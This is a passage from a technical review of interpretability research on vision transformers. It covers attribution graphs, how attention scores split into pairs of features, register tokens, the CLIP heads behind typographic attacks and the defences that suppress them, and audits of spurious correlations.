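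The same gap matters for images. Suppose a head attends to a boat's hull because there is water around it. A graph with fixed attention weights attributes the label "boat" to the hull but leaves out the water's effect on attention, although the encoder might have missed the hull without the water.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The reason for a weight lies in the score before the softmax, which is a product of the two tokens' vectors. If SAEs have already split both vectors into features, one can multiply out the product:

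$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \Big(\sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon\Big)_{\!i}^{\!\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \Big(\sum_n a_n f_n + b + \varepsilon\Big)_{\!j}.$$

Each term pairs one component of the query token with one component of the key token. A component is a feature, the constant $b$ or the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The terms add up to the score before division by $\sqrt{d}$.

In the earlier worked example, the class token attended to a "red" patch with weight 0.6 and to a "round" patch with weight 0.4. The scores behind those weights could look like this, if the class token already carries a "fruit" feature:

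| Part of the class token | Paired with "red", patch 1 | Paired with "round", patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" feature | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Constant | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total score | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The "fruit" feature supplies most of both scores, but removing it changes the weights only to 0.55 and 0.45. The softmax depends on differences between scores, and "fruit" raises both by similar amounts. A feature can therefore supply a large share of a score but have little effect on the weight. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attends to one token may require examining why it doesn't attend to the others, and that they have no automatic way to find those reasons.

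The researchers tested some of their explanations by intervention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the attention scores pointed to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the token "Sally", and only where the relevant heads compute their keys, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. This required altering roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

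No one seems to have published this kind of feature-pair tracing for an image encoder. Position should be easier to handle there than in many language models, which rotate queries and keys according to position, so that part of the score comes from information outside the residual stream. The encoders that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced add position to each patch's vector at the start, where an SAE can pick it up as a feature. The amount of output is a harder problem, because ViT-B/32 computes 360,000 attention scores for one image (12 layers, 12 heads and 50 × 50 pairs of tokens), and with 64 active features per token each score has more than 4,000 terms. A researcher would have to start from the few heads that carry an important edge.

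Existing work on image encoders is coarser. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each head's query-key interaction into modes, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, and measures how much each direction reflects a patch's content, its position or the layer. Most modes are specialised. In the supervised vision transformer, the two directions of a mode are nearly the same, so a token attends to tokens that resemble it in that respect. In DINOv2 they differ more, especially in the middle layers, so a token with one property attends to tokens with another. Nobody has named these directions, so the modes describe how a head behaves in general and do not explain a single attention weight in a given picture. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for readable parts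 of the same interaction, but in language models.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) measured how much attention patches on an object in CLIP and DINOv2 give to patches outside that object. In early layers, patches attend mostly to the rest of their own object, and in later layers to other objects. A graph that keeps patches separate should show the same order, with edges inside an object early on and edges between objects later.

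### Sparse units in place of attention heads

An attention head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads, in which case knowing which head carried an edge explains little. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces each attention layer with thousands of small units, only a few of which are active at any token. Lorsa is trained to predict the attention layer's output from its input, as a transcoder is for an MLP layer.

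Each unit reads one direction and writes one direction. Its activation at token $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V\cdot x_j),$$

so each term of the sum shows how much token $j$ contributed. For Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, each layer gets about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active per token. About a quarter of the units correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads.

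In automated tests, the units were about as readable as SAE features. They did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. The attention weights are less well separated. Performance dropped when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller, so they kept them at full size and had groups of 64 units share them. Units in the same group can move different information but must attend to the same places. Most of the units were also inactive, even after a search for better training settings.

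Lorsa makes the information that attention moves readable, but the queries and keys are still needed to explain the attention weights. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a public tool for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, combines the two approaches. Its graphs contain transcoder features and Lorsa units, and the tool lists the feature pairs that contributed most to each unit's attention.

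The closest work to a test on images is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which replaced both the attention and the MLP layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess model whose input is 64 tokens, one per square. One attention unit is active on squares that the player's own knight can reach, and draws on the square where the knight stands. This description was correct whenever the unit was active, and the unit was active on 61% of the squares that fit the description. On a scale from 1 to 5, chess players rated the consistency of activations at 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention units and 2.05 for raw MLP neurons. Such labels are easier to check in chess, where the rules determine which squares a knight can reach, than in images, where no comparable rules determine where a "fur" unit should be active.

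Nobody appears to have trained Lorsa on an image encoder. The closest equivalent is the transcoder in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which keeps CLIP's attention heads separate.

| Treatment of attention | Question it can answer | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| A node for each feature at each patch, with fixed weights | Which features contributed, and at which patches | Language models, an image generator |
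| Features averaged or added up over the patches | Which features contributed, anywhere in the picture | Supervised vision transformer, CLIP, DINOv2 |
| Feature pairs behind an attention score | Why a head attended to a token | Language models |
| Sparse attention units | Which property moved, and from which token | Language models, a chess model |

*DifFRACT* shows that the first of these four options, keeping the patches separate, is feasible for an image generator with 1,024 positions. It should also be feasible for an encoder with 50 or 197 tokens, and it is the only option that can trace information back to particular patches without a new kind of dictionary.

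### Where a feature is active and what activated it

Researchers often label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. PatchSAE, which Lim and colleagues developed for CLIP, combines the images that most activate a feature with a map of its activation across patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that such methods assume the active patch contains what the feature detects. After several layers of attention, that patch may contain something else.

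The main example is a feature in CLIP ViT-L/14 named "Despair". It is most active on a patch of bare floor, so a label based on that patch would be "floor". Tracing the activation back through the SAE and the encoder to the input patches showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it. The feature is active only when a picture has both spilled pills and a frowning face.

Han and colleagues then started from a blank image and inserted patches one by one, in order of either traced importance or activation. The traced order restored the feature's activation much faster at every layer they tested, and helped a little even for features that seemed local. AttnLRP, which uses special rules to pass credit backwards through attention, was the best of the four tracing methods they compared.

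They also checked 100 features per layer by hand. Features active far from their cause were rare before layer 9, where all of them were class-token features, and reached about 14% at layer 22. That figure is at best a rough guide, because the judgements were subjective and covered only the first 100 features of a Matryoshka SAE, which tend to represent the broadest patterns. The share could be higher or lower in the rest of the dictionary.

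The increase with depth matters for the labels in the residual replacement model, which rely on the most active patches. In late layers, though, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also uses class labels and each feature's direct effect on the class scores, neither of which depends on location.

An attribution graph that keeps patches separate can avoid the mistake if the researcher follows the edges all the way back. The "Despair" node would sit on the floor patch, with incoming edges from earlier features on the pills and the face. A researcher who stopped at this late node, or coloured in the patch where it is active, would get the wrong answer.

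### Background patches that store the whole picture

The outlier tokens that Ro and colleagues studied, the few background patches with unusually large vectors, are an extreme case. They cite a 2023 finding by Darcet and colleagues that these tokens have lost much of the information about their own patch. A classifier trained on them predicts the patch's position and pixels poorly, but classifies the whole image better than one trained on ordinary patches. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* also reports that CLIP and DINOv2 often move information about objects to background tokens.

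Which patch becomes an outlier is partly arbitrary. Ro and colleagues compared the class token's attention in two crops shifted by one patch, the same shift they used to tell local features from global ones. They measured how far, in patches, the attention would have to move to turn one map into the other. In DINOv2 Base, the distance was 0.61 for attention to ordinary patches and 6.96 for attention to outliers. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the distances were 2.50 and 5.39. Two nearly identical images can therefore give graphs in which the same information passes through outlier patches in different places.

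These tokens also look simpler than they are, because a dictionary can reconstruct them accurately with few features. The SAE for CLIP ViT-B/16 averages 30 active features per token but only 13 on outliers, where it leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% overall. On outliers in DINOv2 Base, seven features leave only 0.1% unexplained. A graph would therefore have few nodes and small error nodes at the tokens whose position is the least reliable guide to what they represent. The dominant features at these tokens are also harder to name, because the images that activate them most have less in common.

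Averaging over patches hides where features activate, but the average still reflects the imbalance between outlier tokens and others. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the features that depend on the wider image have a combined activation of about 172 per outlier token and 2.7 per other token. If five of the 256 patches are outliers, they account for 56% of these features' total activation.

### Registers and sparser attention

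Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and training the encoder with them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that the encoder can use these as working space instead of the image patches. This improves an attribution graph, since a node on a register can't be mistaken for a description of the sky. But the graph still has to show which patches wrote to the register and what they wrote, and an average over patches would leave the register out.

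In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens (outliers) in DINOv2 Small, one version of which has four registers. They found that register features represent objects and other meaningful content, while outlier features represent background and texture. This seems to contradict the view that outliers store information about the whole image.

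However, their labels are weak evidence for the texture interpretation. A language model described the patches on which each feature was most active. Outlier tokens occur on plain background, so the descriptions would mention background regardless of what the tokens store. This is the same "Despair" problem as before. Varma and colleagues also projected the activations into CLIP's embedding space and found a similar grouping, but they don't report a score for the agreement.

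They may also have studied different tokens. They defined outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, a rule that labels some patches as outliers in any encoder. They note that earlier work saw the effect emerge in the largest DINOv2 models, but they used the smallest. Many of their outliers could therefore be ordinary patches.

In Varma and colleagues' causal test, switching off the five most active features on the registers lowered the similarity between the encoder's original and altered representations by 48.17%, and switching off the five least active lowered it by 47.05%. For outliers, the drops were 0.31% and 0.28%. Since the choice of features hardly mattered, the damage to the registers probably has another cause. One candidate is the SAE's reconstruction, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original for these specialised tokens. A run with the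 reconstruction in place and every feature left on would settle this. Varma and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the registers as a group. Replacing one register with its average changed the similarity by about 0.01, but replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. Under either explanation, the test shows that DINOv2 depends heavily on its registers but provides little evidence about what the individual features mean.

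*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) addresses the cause by changing how attention weights are computed. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every patch receives a little information from every other. The study replaces softmax with entmax-1.5, which sets the weights for low scores to zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the entmax weights are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. The change is meant to reduce the spread of information about objects into unrelated patches, without adding any tokens.

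Attention weights of exactly zero would also remove edges from an attribution graph before any pruning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports this effect in the language model GPT-2, where training for sparse attention left several heads almost entirely inactive on a test sentence and made the circuit much simpler. But the resulting graph explains the retrained network, so a researcher who wants to know why the released version of CLIP chose a label still has to trace its original dense attention.

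## Finding the attention heads that make CLIP read text

A handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple makes CLIP classify the apple as an iPod, and the word "pizza" makes it classify a dog as a pizza (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to study these typographic attacks. Information about a word in the picture can reach the class token only through attention, so some heads must carry it there. Several groups have tried to find those heads and switch them off.

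### Why a written word can override the object

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that CLIP confuses words with objects because labels and signs in its training pictures often name the thing next to them. They made pictures of written class names and used only the image encoder to match photographs to them. The encoder chose the right name for 15.6% of photographs from 365 kinds of scene and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time on either set.

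CLIP can also recognise letters that don't form familiar words. Given a picture of a random string such as "vfnpcd", it picked the right spelling out of 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues then trained a linear projection of the embedding to discard spelling. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added text rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The projection therefore only partly separated spelling from other visual information in the final embedding.

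The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26 points on average. Iranmanesh and Liu also simulated a household robot, to which they added CLIP because the robot's usual object detector ignores text. Out of 1,199 episodes, they could clearly attribute a failure to the misleading stickers in 59. The stickers succeeded in 67.8% of those 59 episodes, and the robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object. Because the episodes were selected this way, the result doesn't show how often such an attack would happen.

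Researchers usually test defences on three benchmarks. RTA-100 has 1,000 attacked images from 100 categories. Disentangling, by Materzyńska and colleagues, has 180 photographs of 20 objects and uses eight misleading words. PAINT has 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* adds a fourth benchmark, ImageNet-100-Text-D, for more variety. It has 5,000 pictures to which an image-editing model added a wrong label, for example as a neon sign or a watermark. The score is the share of pictures for which CLIP still names the object.

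### Finding heads by where they look

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to see when it contains information about the object and the written word. Information about the object builds up gradually. The word is hard to recover in the first half of the encoder and much easier after that, and at the last layer the classifiers identify it more than 99% of the time. Attention layers add information about the word, while MLP layers tend to reduce it. An attribution graph with features only for the MLP layers would therefore hide much of the computation that reads text in its edges.

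To find the heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's class-token attention to patches fell on the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off one at a time and kept it off if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by one point or ten heads in a row had not helped. This selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of the 576 in ViT-bigG, the largest encoder they tested.

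This search needs labelled pictures, and it ranks heads by attention weights alone, which do not show what a head passes on.

### A separate encoder for each head

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* looks at what the heads pass on. Its transcoder has a separate encoder for each head and one decoder for the whole attention layer:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big([W_1x_1,\ \dots,\ W_hx_h] + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

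Here $x_i$ is the output of head $i$ at one token, the brackets join the heads' features into one list, and $\hat{o}$ approximates what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. Each feature reads from only one head, so a researcher can tell which head it belongs to.

The team trained these transcoders on ImageNet for the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Each transcoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has dimensions, with 128 active at a time. In ViT-B/16, each head has 1,024 features for its 64-dimensional output.

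The transcoder's input is each head's output after attention has mixed the tokens. The original model turns these outputs into the layer's output with a single matrix multiplication, so the transcoder has no nonlinear computation to imitate. It does much the same job as an SAE, and it does not explain why a head attended to a patch.

The restriction to late layers also excludes some reading heads. In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score in Hufe and colleagues' ranking is in layer 6 of 12. It attends more to the patches when a picture contains text, including watermarks in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

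### Recognising a text feature without labels

The first of the study's two measures, the Clarity Score, checks how similar the pictures that activate a feature are. For $N$ such pictures with CLIP embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

The pictures that activate a feature for mallards look alike, while a feature for text might be active on a product label, a book cover and an engraved plaque, which have little else in common. In ViT-B/16, two text features have similarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for two object features. The researchers average the scores of each head's features and select heads more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. This requires no class labels or information about where any text is.

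To check the ranking, they suppressed one head at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered on attacked images. The rank correlation between this recovery and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in the larger ViT-H/14.

The score has a weakness because it measures similarity with CLIP's own embeddings. Written text affects these embeddings, so two unrelated pictures with the same word on them appear similar. When the researchers overlaid words from a set of five on a smaller collection of scoring pictures, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Comparing the same activating pictures with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, restored the correlations to 0.59 and 0.28.

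A low Clarity Score also doesn't prove that a feature detects text. A feature for diagonal edges, or one that mixes several unrelated things, could score just as low.

### Measuring how much comes from the text

The other measure, the normalised Text Attribution Score, tests for text directly. The researchers shrink each picture and print a word in a strip along one side, so they know which patches contain text. If the class token gives patch $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, and $g_j$ is how strongly that patch's content matches the feature, the head contributes $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$ to the feature. Raising the attention score $s_j$, the value before the softmax, changes this contribution at the rate

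$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

Suppose a picture has three patches, and the class token ignores itself:

| Patch | Attention weight | Match with the feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.2 | 8 | 1.04 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0 | −1.40 |

The head contributes 2.8 to the feature. The score sets negative attributions to zero and averages the rest separately for patches with and without text, giving 1.04 and 0.18. The text's share is 1.04 / (1.04 + 0.18), or 0.85. The attention score that Hufe and colleagues use would be 0.2, because most of the attention goes to the dog and the sky.

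Scrambled letters rank the heads similarly to real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. The score therefore identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, scores from blank or solid strips predict a head's effect on attacked pictures about as well as scores from real words (0.55 compared with 0.57), so some of the selected heads may be responding to borders. In ViT-H/14, scores from strips without writing predict the effect much worse than scores from real words.

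### Turning the class token away from the patches

The team used an intervention from Hufe and colleagues that sets the class token's attention in the selected heads to 1 on itself and 0 on every patch. These heads can then no longer bring information about text into the class token. All other heads work as before, and the patches still exchange information.

The table gives average accuracy over the five encoders, in per cent. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains an extra token placed before the class name in the text prompt. The adaptive versions suppress a selected head only when the vector it adds to the class token is unusually long compared with its length on clean pictures.

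| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
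| Text Attribution Score, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The Clarity Score raises accuracy on Disentangling from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 point. Most of that drop comes from ViT-bigG/14, which loses 3.3 points, while the other four encoders lose between 0.3 and 0.8. With the Text Attribution Score, ViT-bigG/14 loses only 0.7, so the Clarity Score probably selects some heads in this encoder that do other useful work. The adaptive version reduces the encoder's loss from 3.3 points to 0.4.

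Dyslexify's figures in the table come from a rerun. Hufe and colleagues' original results, based on more data, average 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT. The PAINT average is slightly better than any result in the table.

The methods also seem to have been scored on different pictures. On Disentangling, the percentages for the new methods only fit a total of 160 pictures, while those for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify fit 180. Twenty objects with eight words each make 160 attacked pictures, so the other 20 probably have no misleading word. Unaltered CLIP gets nearly all of those 20 right, so including them favours the older methods. The Clarity Score's lead on this benchmark is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

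A comparison with random heads supports the Clarity Score's selection. For each encoder, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the selected set. Suppressing the random sets changed average accuracy on pictures with added text by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the encoder. Suppressing the selected heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points, which was more than the best random set achieved in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14.

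### Suppressing features instead of heads

Joseph and colleagues set 495 of the 49,152 SAE features in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 to zero. They selected features that were more active on ImageNet pictures with added text than on the originals, then included other features with similar directions.

Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, but fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet. On the same encoder, Defense-Prefix scored 73% on RTA-100, 66% on PAINT and 83% on Disentangling. Joseph and colleagues' method was ahead on PAINT by about one picture. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88%.

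These results come from a different encoder with different starting accuracies, so they don't show whether suppressing features works better or worse than suppressing heads. Feature suppression acts at the last layer, after the heads have moved the word into the class token, so the SAE has to separate the word from everything else there. Suppressing a head stops the word earlier, but also blocks anything else that head would have brought from the patches.

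### What the sparse dictionary adds

The transcoder only helps choose the heads. The intervention takes place in the original encoder, so the transcoder's reconstruction errors cannot affect CLIP's answer, unlike in a replacement model. A successful intervention therefore confirms the choice of heads but provides little evidence about whether the individual features are meaningful.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tests in its appendix whether choosing heads requires a dictionary. It compares the per-head transcoder with an ordinary transcoder of the same size that reads all heads together, and with a gradient-based ranking that uses no dictionary. It scores each method by its rank correlation with the effect of suppressing each head.

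| How the heads were ranked | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text Attribution Score, per-head transcoder | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text Attribution Score, ordinary transcoder | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Gradients, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity Score, per-head transcoder | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity Score, ordinary transcoder | 0.494 | 0.116 |

A few months earlier, the same team had shown that the dictionary is unnecessary if text can be added to the pictures. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated the Text Attribution Score for random directions in each head's output instead of trained features. The resulting intervention averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the pictures with generated text, slightly more than the trained features achieved. Selecting the heads took under a minute per encoder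 on one graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues score a head by averaging over all its random directions. If a head passes on much more from text patches than from others, most directions will show it. They describe the directions as lottery tickets, a few of which happen to line up with a text feature, but the score may not depend on those few.

The dictionary does matter for the Clarity Score, which depends on features that respond to recognisable things. The score works much better with a separate encoder for each head, because features in the ordinary transcoder mix several heads. Neither study tests the score with random directions, so it is unclear how much of its success depends on training. Three transcoders trained on ViT-B/16 from different random starts led to the same choice of heads, so the choice at least appears stable.

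The dictionary also describes what each head responds to, such as watermarks or product labels, but it does not trace how CLIP gets from strokes to letters to a word. The written-word paths that Ding and colleagues found in icons may end in these heads, but nobody has checked whether suppressing the heads removes those paths.

### Whether reading is a fault

Reading text is mostly a risk for a skin-cancer classifier. When Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to pictures of skin lesions, the accuracy of a CLIP-based model on one melanoma dataset fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Suppressing the reading heads raised it to 81.4%. But an encoder used to search for a brand of medicine or a street sign needs to be able to read. The same kind of intervention lowered ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the losses across all encoders and settings ranged from about 8 to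 30 points.

The November study does not measure this loss. Its adaptive version avoids most of the harm to CLIP's performance on pictures without text, but it is unlikely to preserve reading. It switches the heads off when they are unusually active, so CLIP would lose the ability to read when a picture contains text.

For blocking attacks alone, a simpler method works better than Dyslexify on at least one benchmark. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find words in each picture and blurred them before giving the picture to CLIP. On ImageNet pictures with added text, this beat Dyslexify in all five encoders, with the largest gap at 79.6% to 68.8%. It changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. This adds a step for each picture, but a user can skip it when the text matters.

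Suppressing the class token's attention also leaves information about the text in the patch tokens, which many systems that answer questions about images pass to a language model. For these systems, the November study sets the whole output of the selected heads to zero. This raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 50.7% to 51.7% on the easiest attacked questions, but suppressing random heads raised it to 51.8%. The evidence that a few heads are responsible for reading is therefore much stronger for CLIP's class token than for the patch tokens.

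## Auditing encoders for spurious correlations

Many of the freight cars pictured in ImageNet have graffiti on them. A network trained on these pictures can raise its "freight car" score when it detects graffiti, even though graffiti also appears on walls and bridges. This is called a spurious correlation, or shortcut, because the cue often appears with the class in the training data but does not make a picture belong to it. ImageNet's test pictures are unlikely to expose the problem, because they come from the same sources and show the same cues.

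In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. Graffiti is harmful in this sense for the class "freight car". They sorted nine million photographs by how strongly each activated a graffiti component, and found 179 without a freight car that four different classifiers all labelled "freight car".

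### Switching off the graffiti feature

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests whether its circuits reveal shortcuts of this kind. The researchers took seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats. For each class, they traced a circuit with three features per layer on one picture that contained the cue. Every circuit contained a feature for the cue. In the freight car circuit, the class feature at layer 10 drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels at layer 9.

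They then switched off the cue's feature and measured the effect with a test from Neuhaus and colleagues, which compares real pictures of the class with pictures that show only the cue. The AUC is the probability that a random real picture of the class gets a higher score for the class than a random picture of the cue alone. A model that ignores the cue should have an AUC close to 1.

| Supervised vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
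|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Cue feature switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is the correction method of Neuhaus and colleagues. It splits the score $f_k$ for class $k$ into a constant and contributions $\alpha_l$ from different patterns in the network's final features. A person marks the patterns that show a shortcut, and SpuFix removes their positive contributions:

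$$f_k^{\mathrm{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

If a picture scores 9 for "freight car" and graffiti contributes 3 points, the corrected score is 6. Applying SpuFix to a new network requires matching patterns like the graffiti using all the training pictures of the class. The residual replacement model achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's gain with one picture per class, so the features it found must be useful well beyond the pictures it traced.

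However, the seven shortcuts came from the list that Neuhaus and colleagues published, so the researchers knew which cue to look for and chose pictures that contained it. This confirms that the circuits can show a known shortcut, but gives little evidence about whether someone without the list would have noticed it. The study also doesn't compare switching off the shortcut's feature with switching off another feature from the same circuit, such as the one for containers.

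The seven classes may also be unusually easy to correct. SpuFix raised their average AUC by 0.063, but when Neuhaus and colleagues applied it to 100 classes, the AUC of a Base-size vision transformer trained only on ImageNet rose by 0.009, from 0.850 to 0.859.

The edit could have done some damage that the overall accuracy figures don't show. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so if the edited model misclassified ten more pictures of freight cars, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. Accuracy on the seven classes alone would be more informative.

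### Unexpected cues in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues searched CLIP for problems without starting from a list of suspected ones. For each ImageNet class, they calculated how much each SAE feature at the final class token usually contributes to the similarity between a picture of the class and the class name. They then looked at pictures of other things that scored almost as high as pictures of the class. If a feature contributed over three standard deviations more than usual in one of these pictures, they flagged it and inspected it by hand.

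In CLIP ViT-B/16, they identified 76 problems with ambiguous words (such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine), 78 with compound nouns, 21 with text in the picture and 57 with spurious correlations. They also used 50 shortcuts from Neuhaus and colleagues. It is unclear whether the 57 spurious correlations include some of these.

Longer class descriptions raised the AUC for separating true pictures from misleading ones by 0.135 for the ambiguous words, but changed it by only −0.001 for spurious correlations. Rewording the text can therefore clarify what the user means, but it doesn't stop the image encoder from responding to the wrong cue.

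This search is likely to miss common shortcuts, because they raise the expected contribution. Suppose a feature contributes the same amount whenever its cue is present and nothing otherwise. If the cue appears in a share $p$ of the class's pictures, a picture that shows only the cue lies

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the average. This exceeds 3 only if $p$ is below 10%. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, which gives $z$ = 2.4, so the search would not flag it unless the feeder contributed more than usual. The method is better suited to rare surprises than to cues that the class has relied on all along.

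### Hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues tried to remove two known shortcuts from CLIP ViT-B/32. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model had to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. On Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds, it had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds regardless of whether the background showed land or water.

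They divided the training images by whether the cue was present and selected SAE features that were more active, on average, when the cue was present. They tuned the cut-off on validation images, set the selected features to zero at one layer at a time and measured accuracy on new images. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-performing combination of class and cue. For the last column, accuracy in other groups was allowed to fall by up to four percentage points.

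| Task | Original CLIP | Features removed | Features removed, some loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7 (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 (layer 2) | 36.6 (layer 5) |

The gains without losses elsewhere are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, so the improvement is six pictures. The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with a group of 642 and an improvement of 14. Joseph and colleagues also report the best SAE for each layer, which favours results that are high by chance. The CelebA result is more convincing because accuracy for the worst group rose at every layer, while removing the original neurons hardly helped at any. On Waterbirds, even the highest accuracy for the worst group is below the 50% expected from guessing.

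This method also needs a label for the cue on every training image. An auditor with those labels already suspects the cue, so the experiment tests how well SAE features can remove a known shortcut, not whether they can reveal one.

### Looking for shortcuts automatically

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, propose a way to find shortcuts without cue labels. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 6,144 features and a sparsity of 35 on several vision transformers. They link pairs of features by weights that are the same for every image, adjusted for how often the two are active together.

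Auditing a class involves choosing the feature that most influences its score, then searching for earlier features that are strongly linked to that feature but rarely active on pictures of the class. The pictures come from three datasets to reduce dependence on the biases of any one. In a supervised vision transformer, this method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

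Neuhaus and colleagues had already listed both cues, and Chen and colleagues give no count of false alarms, so we don't know how reliable the method is. The method also treats a feature as causal if it has a strong link to the class and often appears with it, so it would mistake a shortcut present in most pictures of the class for a legitimate cue. The weights also leave out attention, which is how graffiti on one patch reaches the class token.

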